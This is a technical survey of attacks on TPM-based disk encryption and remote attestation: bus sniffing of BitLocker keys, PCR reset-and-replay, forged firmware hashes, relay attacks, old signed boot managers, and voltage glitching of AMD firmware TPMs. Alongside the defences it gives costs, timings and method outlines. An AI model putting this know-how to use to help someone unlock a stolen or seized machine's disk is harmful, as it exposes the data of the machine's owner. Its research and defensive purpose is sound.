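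The best-known BitLocker demonstration is Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019), by Denis Andzakovic. Hector Martin had already read a VMK from a TPM 1.2 chip with an FPGA, a chip that its user can reconfigure for a particular job. Andzakovic repeated the attack on the circuit board of an HP laptop, and it also worked on a Surface Pro 3 with a newer TPM 2.0 chip. The FPGA board cost about NZ$40, and the hardest part was opening the Surface.

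Nurmi extended the attack to SPI in December 2020, using a Dell Latitude E5470. In 2021 Dewaele and Oberson, who had never attacked hardware before, took a couple of days to get the key from a Lenovo ThinkPad. They spent much of the effort finding where to connect, and paid $20 for the laptop's circuit diagrams.

Two results in February 2024 drew wider attention. *Beating Bitlocker In 43 Seconds* (Fabio, 2024) reports that the researcher stacksmashing built a sniffer for less than $10 around a Raspberry Pi Pico, a hobbyist's circuit board. Critics objected that his laptop was ten years old. According to Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker key sniffing is still possible on modern Windows 11 laptops*, Stu Kennedy had meanwhile retrieved a key from a 2023 Lenovo X1 Carbon running Windows 11. That November, NVISO used the same Dell model as Nurmi, now with Windows 11, because its TPM works the same way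 as those in current Dell and HP business laptops.

| Date | Source | Machine and bus | Equipment cost | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Pulse Security | Surface Pro 3, LPC | about NZ$40 | – |
| December 2020 | Nurmi | Dell Latitude E5470, SPI | – | under a minute to capture |
| 2021 | Dewaele and Oberson | Lenovo ThinkPad L440, LPC | $49 | a couple of days |
| February 2024 | Fabio | laptop about ten years old | under $10 | 43 seconds |
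| February 2024 | Tom's Hardware | Lenovo X1 Carbon Gen 11, SPI | – | – |
| November 2024 | NVISO | Dell Latitude E5470, SPI | about €300 | a few hours at most |

The times are not comparable because Nurmi's covers only the recording, while Dewaele and Oberson's includes learning how to do the attack. The prices leave out labour and, in some cases, ordinary workshop tools.

More recent figures are in the same range. Wavestone's *BitLocker Overview* (2026) still lists sniffing as a threat to machines without a PIN, and estimates that the equipment costs €140. HP (2026) says that someone with minimal training and $20 of hardware can do it in under a minute, though HP made this claim while launching a product to counter the attack.

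Preparation remains the main obstacle. Wetzels (2022) warns in *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets* that on some laptops the useful contacts are under other parts or on the far side of the board, so the attacker has to take the whole machine apart. Two versions of the same motherboard may also use different buses. These difficulties matter much more to someone with ten minutes in a hotel room than to someone who has stolen the laptop and can work on it for a month.

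### Disk encryption on Linux

Sniffing works against any software that has a discrete TPM release a key over an unencrypted bus. Wetzels compared BitLocker with five Linux options: systemd-cryptsetup, clevis, luks-tpm2, safeboot and coreboot. None of them encrypted the TPM's replies, and only safeboot required a PIN or other second factor by default.

The Linux programs Wetzels examined use LUKS, the standard Linux format for encrypted disks. Its chain of keys is much like BitLocker's. A master key encrypts the data, and several "keyslots" each hold an encrypted copy of that key. The TPM releases a secret that opens one keyslot. With clevis, the secret crosses the bus in a different format, but an attacker who looks for that format can still find it. Wetzels wrote software that recognised both formats.

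This is no longer true of every Linux system. Dell wrote in February 2024 that Ubuntu's disk encryption encrypts its exchange with the TPM.

### What a start-up PIN stops

If BitLocker requires a PIN, the TPM does not unseal the VMK until the user enters it correctly. A thief who steals a switched-off laptop and doesn't know the PIN therefore can't get the key by recording the bus. Nearly everyone who has demonstrated the attack recommends setting a PIN.

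However, a PIN only controls when the key crosses the bus and does not encrypt the key. As Nurmi points out, someone who is recording when the owner enters the PIN can still capture the key. Wetzels describes how an attacker could hide a small recorder inside the laptop, then collect it later or have it transmit the key by radio. The attacker then needs either access twice or a radio link, and the victim must not notice.

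A PIN also doesn't stop an employee who knows it from gaining administrator rights. University of Hawaii West Oahu's *Bypassing BitLocker Encryption Via Physical Technique* cites an October 2025 report on using SPI traffic to decrypt PIN-protected disks.

If BitLocker is set up with a start-up key on a USB stick, it needs both the TPM's secret and the one on the stick to decrypt the VMK, so a recording of the TPM's traffic should not be enough. This helps little if the owner keeps the stick in the laptop bag, where a thief can take both.

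Many companies use neither, for practical reasons. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* warns that people who forget a PIN are locked out until their support team finds the recovery key, and that a machine waiting for a PIN cannot restart unattended after an update. Microsoft's Network Unlock feature lets a machine with a PIN start without anyone entering it, but only while a cable connects the machine to a particular company server, so it helps with office desktops but not with laptops used elsewhere.

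Unattended devices are harder to protect, because nobody is there to type a PIN. If the device stores the PIN and enters it automatically, a thief who steals the device also gets the PIN.

### Encrypted sessions

The TPM 2.0 standard has a defence that asks nothing of the user, called parameter encryption. It works in three steps:

1. The start-up software chooses a random number, encrypts it with a public key belonging to the TPM, and sends it over the bus.
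2. The TPM decrypts the number with its private key. Both sides then use it to derive the same temporary key, called a session key.
3. The TPM encrypts the VMK with the session key before sending it, and the software decrypts it on arrival.

Someone who records the whole exchange cannot decrypt the number or the VMK, because the private key stays in the TPM. The method encrypts only the first parameter of a command or reply, which is enough here because the first parameter of the reply to an unseal command is the secret.

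An attacker who only records the traffic therefore fails, but one who can also alter it may succeed. This attacker could put a device between the two chips and answer the software's request for a public key with their own key. The software would then encrypt the random number for the attacker, who could open a separate session with the real TPM and pass messages between it and the software. To prevent this, the start-up software must verify that the public key belongs to a genuine TPM.

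The endorsement key can provide that assurance because the manufacturer certifies it. Dell says the endorsement keys in its discrete TPMs can support encrypted sessions. The Trusted Computing Group has published guidance for developers on passive and active attacks on the bus.

Even then, the TPM cannot verify what is talking to it, although the software has verified the TPM. Wetzels, citing the researcher Trammell Hudson, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the processor would need a secret of its own to identify itself and has nowhere to keep one before the disk is unlocked. An attacker who takes the processor's place and gets the expected values into the PCRs, for example by resetting the TPM separately, could open an encrypted session and have the TPM send them the VMK.

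HP announced TPM Guard in March 2026. According to HP, as quoted by SecurityWeek, the factory installs a shared key that ties each TPM to one processor, and the TPM then sends all its replies through an authenticated, encrypted channel. A TPM moved to another machine should not work. If HP's description is right, this would close the gap that the endorsement key leaves open, but so far the only evidence comes from HP.

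HP planned to deliver TPM Guard as a firmware update in July 2026 and has proposed it to the Trusted Computing Group as a standard. Ian Pratt, HP's head of PC security technology, expects that standard to take a couple of years to roll out, according to ITPro's *It’s not a good look for the PC ecosystem as a whole*.

### Removing the bus, or guarding the case

Moving the TPM into the processor also stops bus sniffing completely. Wetzels recommends a firmware TPM where possible, but researchers have found other weaknesses in firmware TPMs. TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job* describes one that lets an attacker restore old TPM data to get more guesses at a PIN.

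Computer makers can also try to detect when someone opens the case. Dell's business PCs can stop during start-up if the case has been opened. The latest models can instead change a PCR, and the TPM then won't release the VMK if the administrator has included that PCR in BitLocker's policy. This lets measured boot record that the case was opened, which it normally doesn't do.

Erasing a machine when someone opens it depends on the switch that detects the opening. Pratt told ITPro that instructors at the Black Hat security conference had taught a class in August 2025 how to disable such a switch before removing the cover. HP developed TPM Guard even though its machines could already erase themselves when opened.

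### Microsoft, Dell and the missing fix

Microsoft regards the attack as a known limit of BitLocker's default settings. When Andzakovic reported his results, the company replied that they contained "nothing new or novel", that they applied to all discrete TPMs, and that it had told customers in 2008 to add a PIN or another start-up check if such attacks worried them. It also doubted that a firmware TPM would help much, because an attacker could target the computer's memory instead.

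Microsoft's documentation classes the attack as one by an attacker with "skill and lengthy physical access". Stacksmashing timed his attack because of the word "lengthy", and it took 43 seconds. A prepared attacker therefore needs very little time, though the 43 seconds do not include the preparation.

The description is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's post on BitLocker's threat model, which describes the attacker as a common thief who has full physical access to the laptop and no passwords. Such a thief has plenty of time, so the only remaining barrier is skill, and published instructions have reduced the skill needed. By February 2024, Kennedy's website had guides for seven modern laptops.

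Dell also plays down the risk, arguing that an attacker has to develop a method for each model and that models change too often for the attack to spread widely. This argument has weakened since people began publishing their methods, because one guide can cover the thousands of identical laptops that a company may buy. Pratt is also less concerned about spies than about the laptops people lose every day, which can pass from an ordinary thief to a criminal group that knows how to use the data.

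Dell's argument about the remedy is stronger. Its discrete TPMs already support encrypted sessions, and Dell says Windows could solve the problem in software by using those sessions, as Ubuntu has. Microsoft leaves protection to customers, who can set a PIN.

Windows still appears not to encrypt this traffic. Andzakovic found no encryption in 2019, and Nurmi found none in 2020. Dewaele and Oberson hoped that Windows 11 might add it, since that version requires a TPM 2.0 chip. But in November 2024 NVISO wrote that Microsoft had not implemented the feature, and it read the key from a Windows 11 machine. Wavestone's warning and HP's product launch, both from early 2026, also suggest that the traffic is still unencrypted.

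From September 2025, Windows 11 can use hardware-accelerated BitLocker on new processors that support it. This feature keeps the keys that encrypt the disk's data in a protected form, and Microsoft presents it as a defence against attacks on the processor and its memory. It does not prevent bus sniffing, because it protects keys after they reach the processor and sniffing captures the VMK on its way there.

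### Why sniffing does not forge a quote

The VMK crosses the bus because the processor needs it to unlock the disk. The processor never needs the attestation key, which leaves the TPM only in encrypted form, if at all. Someone who records a remote attestation sees the verifier's fresh number, some PCR values and a signature, none of which is secret. Sniffing alone therefore does not let anyone forge a quote.

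The exchange that certifies an attestation key sends the certificate authority's secret over the bus. An attacker who captures the secret still can't use it to certify their own key, because the TPM releases it only for an attestation key that the TPM holds.

Keys that come from outside the TPM are more exposed. Wetzels gives the example of Windows 10 IoT Core, a version of Windows for small connected devices, in which the device and Microsoft's cloud service share a key. During set-up, that key crosses the bus to the TPM unencrypted. An attacker listening to the bus at that point can copy the key, but one who starts listening later sees only the access tokens that the TPM signs with it. Wetzels is not very worried about the key being copied, since set-up normally happens before an attacker has the device, but thinks that stolen tokens could matter for some devices.

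An attacker who has sniffed the VMK can still mislead a verifier indirectly. With write access to the disk, they can alter programs that load after the stages measured boot covers. The attestation key would stay safe in the TPM, but the machine could run malicious software and produce a genuine quote with approved PCR values, because the measurements never included the altered programs.

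## Valid quotes that misreport what a machine runs

A verifier can receive a quote from a genuine TPM, signed with a key that nobody has stolen, and still be wrong about what the machine is running. The attestation key protects only the last step, when the TPM signs the contents of its platform configuration registers (PCRs). An attacker can interfere earlier by clearing and refilling the PCRs or by replacing the code that makes the first measurement. An attacker can also pass the verifier's request to a different computer, or run an old, vulnerable program that the machine still accepts.

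### Clearing the registers and refilling them

Software can add measurements to a PCR but cannot remove them, which protects the boot record only until the register returns to its starting value. In the earlier toy example, the approved measurements of 12, 45 and 30 left the register at 33, while an altered boot loader left it at 40. If the register goes back to 0 while the altered software is running, that software can send 12, 45 and 30, and the register will hold 33, the approved value. The attacker can get these numbers from the event log of any normal start.

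In July 2004, Bernhard Kauer discovered that software could clear a TPM of version 1.1, an early generation, by setting one bit in the chip's control register while the rest of the computer kept running. He published the finding in 2007, and Werling and colleagues quote his conclusion that it "breaks the remote attestation and sealing features of those chips". According to *A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018), Kauer also forced a reset electrically. His remedy was to replace the ordinary boot chain with a boot loader built on AMD's dynamic root of trust, a shorter chain that a processor can start while the machine is running.

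### Sleep as a way to reset

The problem returned in TPM 2.0 through power management. When a PC sleeps, it cuts power to most components, including the TPM, and the PCRs lose their contents. The operating system is therefore supposed to have the TPM save its state to permanent memory before the PC sleeps, and the firmware has the TPM restore that state when the PC wakes. Han and colleagues modified a Linux kernel to skip the save, so the TPM had no saved state to restore.

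In this case, a TPM 1.2 chip goes into a failure mode and stays unusable until the machine restarts, while a TPM 2.0 chip returns an error and then accepts a command to start afresh with empty PCRs. The 2.0 specification expected the computer's firmware to take "corrective action" at this point, but did not say what that should be.

The researchers tested eleven combinations of computer and TPM. The reset worked on all six that had TPM 2.0, in computers from Intel, Dell, Gigabyte and ASUS. It worked on none of the five that had TPM 1.2. Four of those five entered failure mode. The fifth, a Dell desktop, kept its PCR values through sleep, apparently because it never cut the TPM's power. The same Dell model with the same firmware version was vulnerable when it had a TPM 2.0 chip.

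Replaying the measurements then restored the approved values on five of the six machines. PCR 4, which records the boot loader, began with 1C2549F2 under the original software and DF5AD048 under the altered software. After the attack it began with 1C2549F2 again. The exception was a Gigabyte desktop whose log contained two measurements that the firmware had never sent to the TPM, so replaying the log gave the wrong result. This bug offers little protection, because an attacker who noticed it could presumably leave those two entries out. It would also make an honest verifier that recalculated the PCRs from the same log reject a healthy machine.

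Han and colleagues designed their attack with remote attestation as the target. Their attacker has administrator rights, has changed the boot loader or kernel, and wants to hide the change from a company server that checks the machine. The attacker doesn't need physical access, because software can both trigger the sleep and perform the replay.

A second flaw described in the same paper affects the dynamic root of trust, which Kauer had recommended as the solution. The program tboot uses Intel's version of this feature to start a Linux system in a measured state. Intel's hardware measures tboot before running it, but the measurement covered only tboot's code and fixed data, not the writable memory where tboot kept the addresses of its TPM routines. An attacker could change those addresses before the machine went to sleep. When the machine woke, the hardware measured tboot, found it unchanged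 and ran it. Tboot then called the attacker's routine, which sent the approved measurements in place of the real ones. The flaw was in tboot, so it did not depend on the TPM's version.

The tboot project adopted the researchers' fix. The sleep flaw, CVE-2018-6622, was harder to fix because each computer maker had to change its own firmware. Intel and Dell were working on patches when the paper appeared. Han and colleagues also wanted the specification changed so that a TPM 2.0 chip with no saved state would enter failure mode, as older chips do. The only protection for an unpatched machine was to turn sleep off. The tests are now eight years old, so they are weak evidence of how many current PCs have the flaw. Werling and colleagues cite 2024 work in which a group called Hacky Solutions again reset discrete TPMs without touching the hardware.

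### A laptop and a desktop in under ten minutes

Firmware patches do not stop an attacker who can open the case. In 2025 Werling and colleagues repeated the physical form of Kauer's attack on a Lenovo ThinkPad T480 laptop and on a desktop with an ASRock B850 Pro motherboard. Both machines had the same model of Infineon TPM 2.0 chip and ran Windows 11 with BitLocker's default settings. These settings seal the Volume Master Key (VMK) to PCRs 7 and 11 and do not require a PIN.

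The researchers started each machine from a USB stick containing Linux. Measured boot had worked correctly up to this point, since PCR 7 recorded a Linux start and the TPM would not have released the key. The researchers then reset only the TPM by causing a brief electrical interruption on the motherboard. Linux kept running, but the PCRs returned to zero.

The log from the Linux start contained all but one of the measurements the researchers needed. The missing one was for PCR 7, which records the certificate that validated the boot loader. Microsoft uses different certificates for Windows and Linux boot loaders, but both are public, so the researchers calculated the measurement that a Windows start would have produced and sent that. They didn't need to send anything for PCR 11, because BitLocker requires it to be zero and the reset had already cleared it.

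The TPM released the VMK, which gave the researchers read and write access to the whole Windows disk. They needed less than ten minutes of physical access to each machine, most of it spent on the hardware, and the equipment cost between nothing and $5. They say the attack also works on disks encrypted with LUKS, the Linux format, though an attacker has to find out which PCRs the owner chose.

Werling and colleagues consider this easier than sniffing the bus. They put the cost saving at 98.5 to 100 per cent, which is too high, since their own list of sniffing equipment starts at about $10. A better argument is that a reset takes less skill. To sniff a key, an attacker has to make good contact with several signal lines at once and record them cleanly, whereas a reset involves one line and the rest is software. But the attacker also has to be able to start the machine from another system, which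 sniffing does not require.

Several obvious defences fail:

- Encrypted sessions between processor and TPM keep out an eavesdropper, but the attacker's own Linux system can open one like any other software.
- A firmware password that blocks starting from USB can often be removed by resetting the firmware's settings, and some firmware bugs let code run before the password prompt.
- Hiding the event log from the operating system would slow an attacker down, but many measurements are predictable anyway, and a remote verifier needs the log to make sense of the PCRs.

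A PIN protects the disk. Some motherboards may also tie the two resets together closely enough to prevent the attack. Werling and colleagues tested only two designs, and the attack worked on both.

### Why the TPM would sign the replayed values

Han and colleagues showed that the PCRs held the approved values, and Werling and colleagues showed that the TPM would unseal a secret based on those values. Neither paper describes presenting a forged quote to a verifier, but the same values would be enough to produce one, because the TPM reads the same registers to sign a quote as to unseal a secret and doesn't record how a value got there.

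Deceiving a verifier would take somewhat more preparation than opening a BitLocker disk, because BitLocker's default settings involve two registers, while a careful verifier asks for all the boot registers and the log of what was measured into them. The machine's owner can start the approved system once, save the log, then start the altered system, reset the TPM and replay every log entry into it. When the verifier sends its fresh number, the TPM signs it together with the approved values. The machine returns the saved log, which matches those values, and the signature is genuine, so every check succeeds.

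A start-up PIN is no help here. It keeps out a thief who does not know it, but the owner does.

### What the reset counter can reveal

The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) gives every signed statement, including quotes, a standard header with a count of the TPM's resets, a count of its restarts (such as waking from sleep) and its firmware version. If someone resets the TPM to clear the PCRs, the reset count goes up by one. Replaying measurements does not lower it, so the quote still contains evidence of the reset.

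Ken Goldman, an editor of the specification, pointed this out to the Linux developer Bottomley in an exchange in *Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security* (Bottomley, 2018). He wrote that the counter can detect the attack but not protect against it. Bottomley replied that someone would have to add a check for it. BitLocker's usual condition covers only PCRs, so the TPM releases the VMK whatever the counter's value.

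An ordinary restart also adds one to the counter, so a verifier can't detect an extra reset from the count alone. If the count rises by two between Monday's quote and Tuesday's, there is a reset to explain only if the machine restarted fewer than two times in between. The verifier therefore needs both an earlier quote from the same TPM and a separate, trustworthy record of how often the machine has restarted since. Nobody keeps such a record for a travelling laptop. The operator of a data centre might keep one for its servers, but it would not convince a verifier who suspects the operator.

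Even a correct reset count does not prove that the TPM reset when the processor did, because the counter records only TPM resets. Someone who controls the wiring could in principle hold back the TPM's reset when the processor restarts and trigger it later, and the count would still rise by one, as expected.

The TPM also adds a hidden offset, different for each key, to the reset count and firmware version in its quotes, because the true values could help outsiders recognise the same TPM in different places. If the same key signed two quotes, a verifier can subtract one reset count from the other to learn how many resets took place between them, but it can't learn the true total. If the owner creates a new attestation key and gets a certificate for it, the new quotes can't be compared with the earlier ones. The specification exempts attestation keys in the TPM's "endorsement hierarchy", a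 family of keys under separate control, so their quotes contain the true numbers. A verifier that relies on the reset count should require one of these keys or reject unexplained key changes.

Linux detects resets differently. The TPM generates a new internal secret at each reset, and the kernel can derive the keys for its sessions with the TPM from that secret. If someone resets the TPM while the kernel is running, those sessions fail immediately. Bottomley preferred this to a counter that works only if software checks it. The method protects the kernel from an attacker on the bus, but it doesn't help a verifier when the attacker controls the kernel. Werling and colleagues note that an attacker who supplies the Linux system can disable this protection.

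### First code that reports a false hash

An attacker who controls the first code to run does not need to reset anything, because that code can send the TPM a stored copy of the approved firmware's hash instead of calculating one. The log matches the PCRs, the reset counter has risen by one as after any normal start, and the quote contains no trace of the attack.

John Butterworth and colleagues built such an attack in 2013 and called it the "tick". As Chevalier and colleagues describe it, the tick is a 51-byte change to the first code to run, which then reports a genuine BIOS (the older name for a PC's start-up firmware) while modified code runs. The researchers installed it through a flaw in the BIOS update process. It worked because some manufacturers left the first code out of the measurements, so nothing recorded the change. Measuring that code would not reliably have exposed the tick,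 because the modified code could also have sent a false hash of itself.

A careless manufacturer can leave a similar gap by measuring only part of the firmware. An attacker can then hide malicious code in the rest, and the first code to run, though unmodified, will still report the approved value. BootKeeper, a tool from Chevalier and colleagues, examines a firmware image for these faults before anyone installs it. It checks that the image contains a real hash function, that nothing alters the result on its way to the TPM, and that the measurements cover all the code that can run. A company can use the tool to reject a bad update, but a remote verifier can't use it to find out what is in a machine's flash memory, because the only evidence of that comes from the code under suspicion.

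Two remedies try to address this. Butterworth and colleagues proposed a timing check that doesn't use a TPM. The firmware calculates a checksum of itself in response to a challenge, and code that has to hide a modification while doing so should take measurably longer. Manufacturers have mostly chosen instead to put the first code where an attacker cannot rewrite it, as Intel Boot Guard and HP Sure Start do. This protection is stronger, but it still depends on trusting the new component, and Chevalier and colleagues note that researchers have since found attacks on Boot Guard. To rely on this protection, a verifier also has to know that the machine has it and that the manufacturer turned it on.

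### Another machine's TPM

In a relay attack, an infected machine forwards the verifier's nonce to a clean second computer and returns that computer's quote as its own. The attacker does not tamper with the TPM that signs the quote. Bryan Parno described this problem in 2008 and named it the cuckoo attack.

Whether the relay does harm depends on what the attestation is for. Some verifiers only need to send data to approved software, and it matters little where that software runs. They have a good defence, because the quote has a field for data the caller chooses. The approved software can create a new encryption key, combine a hash of its public half with the verifier's fresh number, and have the TPM sign the combination. The verifier then encrypts its data to that key, so an infected machine in the middle can pass the data along but cannot read it.

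This defence assumes that the second computer is running the software it reports. An attacker who owns that computer can reset its TPM, replay the approved measurements and run whatever software they like, including the program that creates the encryption key. One such machine could answer attestation requests on behalf of any number of others.

The defence also does not help a verifier who needs to check a particular machine, such as an employer checking one laptop or an inspector on site with one server, because that verifier has to know which TPM belongs in which computer. For a user sitting at the machine, Parno suggested a label on the case with a fingerprint of the TPM's public key, which a phone could read and compare with the key behind the quote. He also proposed a dedicated port wired directly to the TPM, so that a trusted device could communicate with it without going through the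 computer's software.

A remote verifier can't read a label on the machine or plug anything into it. It depends on a list that someone made when the manufacturer built the machine or the owner took delivery, and on the TPM still being in the same machine. A soldered TPM is awkward to move, but the desktop that Werling and colleagues attacked had its TPM on a plug-in module, which anyone can move to another compatible computer.

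Timing the reply would not reliably expose a relay, because the delay a relay adds is small next to the time that a TPM takes to sign. In Moghimi's measurements, a round trip on one network took less than a hundredth as long as a signature from Intel's firmware TPM. The delay from a relay to the next room would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. If the second machine has a faster TPM, the relayed answer might even arrive earlier than expected.

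Anonymous attestation makes this problem worse. The Trusted Computing Group has the TPM omit the signer's name from a quote if the key uses the anonymous scheme, ECDAA, because the name would identify the TPM. This suits users who don't want websites to track their laptops. But a verifier that can't tell which TPM signed a quote can't check that TPM against a list, so it has no direct way to tell whether the quote came from the right machine or from another one answering in its place.

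### Old boot managers with valid signatures

A quote can also be accurate and still give the verifier too much confidence, because approved software may have a known flaw. A recent example is BitUnlocker, an attack on BitLocker that exploits a flaw in the boot manager, the Microsoft program that starts Windows. Microsoft's security research team, STORM, found the flaw, which was published as CVE-2025-48804 on 8 July 2025, according to Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2025).

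When a PC starts Windows' recovery system, the boot manager loads a file that contains the recovery image and checks that the image is genuine. STORM found that an attacker could put a second image in the same file. The boot manager checked the genuine image but then started the second, which could open a command prompt with the disk already decrypted. Microsoft fixed the boot manager in its July 2025 updates.

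The old boot manager still worked after the correction. Intrinsec's *BitLocker bypass* describes how the French security firm got into fully updated machines by supplying a boot manager from before July 2025 on a USB stick or over the network. Secure boot checks who signed a boot manager, and Microsoft had signed this one. The attack takes a few minutes and no special equipment. According to ThreatCluster's *New BitUnlocker Attack Compromises Windows 11 Disk Encryption in Minutes*, the first public demonstration code appeared on 30 April 2026.

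The TPM releases the VMK because PCR 7 records the certificate behind the boot manager's signature and not the program's version. A seal to the longer list of PCRs, which includes PCR 4, would have behaved differently:

| What starts the machine | PCR 4 (boot loader code) | PCR 7 (policy and certificate) | PCR 11 before unsealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current boot manager | expected | expected | zero |
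| Old boot manager, same certificate | changed | expected | zero |
| Old boot manager, different Microsoft certificate | changed | changed | zero |
| Linux boot loader | changed | changed | zero |

This attack doesn't require resetting the TPM or replaying anything. The PCRs accurately record the boot, and the second row matches the first in both registers that BitLocker checks by default.

A remote verifier can do better than BitLocker if it uses all the evidence. If it checks only PCR 7, it will accept the old boot manager, but if it also requests PCR 4, it receives a hash of the boot manager that actually ran and can compare it with a list of current versions. The list has to be up to date, because if it still contains every boot manager that Microsoft ever approved, the verifier will accept the old one.

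### Version numbers and revoked certificates

Intrinsec mainly advises setting a PIN, which stops a thief whichever boot manager is running. A lasting repair must prevent machines from running the old boot manager, and there are two ways to do that.

One protection is the Secure Version Number that Microsoft gives its boot managers. A machine that has stored a minimum number can reject any boot manager with a lower one, even if its signature is valid. Microsoft can then retire a faulty release by raising the minimum, without revoking the certificate that also signed the good releases. But an attacker who can restore an older copy of the minimum can run the older boot manager again.

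The other is revocation: Microsoft could add the certificate that signed the vulnerable boot managers to the list of forbidden hashes and certificates in each PC's firmware. On most PCs in use, this certificate dates from 2011. Microsoft has not revoked it everywhere because it also signed a great deal of legitimate software (unwire.hk, 2026). Once a machine's firmware forbids the certificate, the machine will no longer start from an old recovery stick or installation disk, and it won't start Windows unless its boot manager has already been replaced. VPNCentral's *BitUnlocker PoC Shows How Windows 11 BitLocker Can Be Bypassed* reports that Microsoft recommends introducing the change in stages for this reason. The change also alters what PCR 7 records, so BitLocker has to seal its key again or users will be asked for the recovery key.

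According to Intrinsec, the problem extends beyond the 2011 certificate, which press accounts treat as the whole problem. Microsoft has been moving PCs to a 2023 certificate, but it signed boot managers under that one too before it knew about the flaw. On a PC that has made the move, an old boot manager signed under the 2023 certificate leaves PCR 7 unchanged in the same way. Replacing the certificate therefore reduces the number of vulnerable programs an attacker can choose from but does not eliminate them, so the version number is also needed.

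Microsoft's procedure KB5025885, published in May 2023, includes both measures. It also blocks downgrade attacks that exploit bitpixie, a separate boot manager flaw that left the BitLocker key in memory after a partial restart. Attackers revived that flaw on patched machines in the same way, by loading an old boot manager. Three years after its publication, Intrinsec still describes the procedure as cumbersome and far from widely adopted. A PC can have every ordinary monthly update installed and still accept the old program.

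A verifier can delete the old boot managers from its reference values in an afternoon, without waiting for all those PCs to be updated. From then on, a quote that includes PCR 4 will reveal any machine that starts one of them. But the verifier will also reject every uncompromised machine that has not yet installed the new version, so the organisation running the verifier has to decide how many of those it is willing to lock out.

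## faulTPM and voltage attacks on AMD firmware TPMs

Since a firmware TPM has no exposed bus, attackers have targeted the security processor that runs it. Researchers in Berlin took control of AMD's security processor by briefly lowering its supply voltage during start-up. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) used this method on server processors to extract the keys that sign their attestation reports. *faulTPM* (Jacob et al., 2023) used it on AMD's PC processors to read the firmware TPM's entire stored state.

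### The key that the first code checks

The AMD Secure Processor is a small ARM processor with its own memory, and it starts before the main cores. Its first program, the ROM boot loader, is in read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture, not even AMD. The rest of its firmware is in a flash chip on the motherboard, which anyone who opens the case can rewrite, so the boot loader has to check what it loads:

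1. It reads AMD's root key, a public key, from the flash chip.
2. It hashes the key and compares the result with a value stored in the ROM.
3. If the two match, it loads the next boot stage from flash and uses the root key to check AMD's signature on it.
4. That stage prepares the memory, loads the PC's ordinary start-up firmware and starts the main cores. A small operating system then takes over the Secure Processor and runs the firmware TPM.

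An attacker can write their own public key to the flash chip and sign their own firmware with the matching private key. Only the comparison in step 2 stops the boot loader from accepting that key. If the boot loader accepted it, the firmware would pass the signature check in step 3, which uses the accepted key.

### A voltage drop during one comparison

A processor computes correctly only within a certain range of supply voltage. If the voltage falls too low for too long, the processor crashes, but a very short drop may instead corrupt one result or make the processor skip an instruction. In voltage fault injection, or glitching, an attacker deliberately causes such a drop at a moment when the resulting error is useful to them.

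Buhren and Krachenfels found that moment without needing to know the ROM boot loader's code. They recorded the traffic between the processor and the flash chip during a normal start, then changed one bit of the stored root key and recorded another start. In the normal start, the processor read the key, paused briefly and went on reading, but with the altered key it never resumed after the pause. The comparison therefore had to take place during the pause.

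AMD's processors adjust their own voltage by sending commands to a regulator on the motherboard. The researchers connected a microcontroller, a cheap single-chip computer, so that it could also send commands to the regulator. It requested a voltage too low for the Secure Processor to work, then almost immediately requested the normal one. Because the regulator reacts slowly, the voltage had only begun to fall when the second command arrived. The interval between the commands determined how far it fell.

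Most attempts failed, and the microcontroller then reset the processor and tried again. Each attempt took just over three seconds. When the processor continued reading from flash after the pause, it had accepted the false key and was about to run the attacker's firmware. The researchers tested one Epyc server processor from each of three generations, which AMD calls Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. Once they had tuned the timing, the results were as follows:

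| Processor | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epyc 7281 (Zen 1) | 36 | 18,309 | 1 in 509 |
| Epyc 7272 (Zen 2) | 6 | 3,467 | 1 in 578 |
| Epyc 72F3 (Zen 3) | 6 | 4,653 | 1 in 776 |

The faulTPM paper reports average waits for a success of 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. Dividing the attempts by the successes gives about 27 and 41 minutes. None of these figures is precise, because six successes is a small sample and they did not arrive evenly. All are under an hour, which is short for an attacker who can leave the equipment running. Tuning took longer, though the first success on each processor came in less than six hours. The microcontroller and the device for rewriting the flash chip cost about $42 together.

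### From running code to the TPM's stored state

An attacker who can run code on the Secure Processor must still decrypt the TPM's secrets. A firmware TPM has no permanent memory of its own, so AMD's keeps its state in an encrypted file on the same flash chip as the firmware. Anyone with access to the flash chip can copy this file, but reading it requires a key that only the processor can compute.

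Jacob and colleagues worked out how the processor computes it. They modified the Secure Processor's firmware so that it recorded every cryptographic operation while the machine started, then followed the chain of calculations back to its origin. The chain begins with a 128-bit secret that is different in every processor and never changes:

1. The Secure Processor's cryptographic unit uses the secret as a key to decrypt a constant.
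2. A standard function turns the output into two longer values.
3. The firmware mixes two further items into each value: a hash of the public key that verifies the TPM program, and the program's identification number.
4. One of the results becomes the key that encrypts the TPM's state. The other becomes the key that protects the state against tampering.

Only the chip's secret is confidential. The constant is the same for every chip, and the items in the third step are not secret, so anyone who has the output of the first step can do the remaining steps on another computer.

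AMD tried to protect the secret even from the Secure Processor's own firmware, which can tell the cryptographic unit to use the secret as a key but cannot read it. On Zen 2 and earlier processors, Jacob and colleagues got around this because the unit also accepted a key that lay partly in protected memory and partly in readable memory. They chose a position where they knew 15 of the key's 16 bytes and had the unit encrypt a test message. They could then try each of the 256 possible values for the unknown byte to see which gave the same result. Repeating this one byte at a time took at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses for the whole secret, compared with up to 2¹²⁸ for guessing all 16 bytes together.

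Zen 3 processors reject keys in such positions, but this does not protect the TPM. The attacker's program can have the unit perform the first step, exactly as AMD's firmware does, and save the output. Because the constant never changes, that output is as useful as the secret itself.

### Unsealing without meeting the conditions

Jacob and colleagues could use the decrypted state to open sealed objects. A TPM arranges its objects in a tree, and it encrypts and authenticates each one with keys derived from the seed of the object above it. AMD's firmware TPM normally keeps a copy of the top object's seed in its stored state. The researchers' program tried every 256-bit sequence in the decrypted state as the seed until one produced the right authentication code for the object. It then used that seed to decrypt the object.

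The program needed neither the approved PCR values nor the PIN. Under the TPM standard, the TPM checks such conditions before it releases a secret, but they are not part of the encryption key. An attacker who decrypts the object on another computer therefore never runs the code that checks them.

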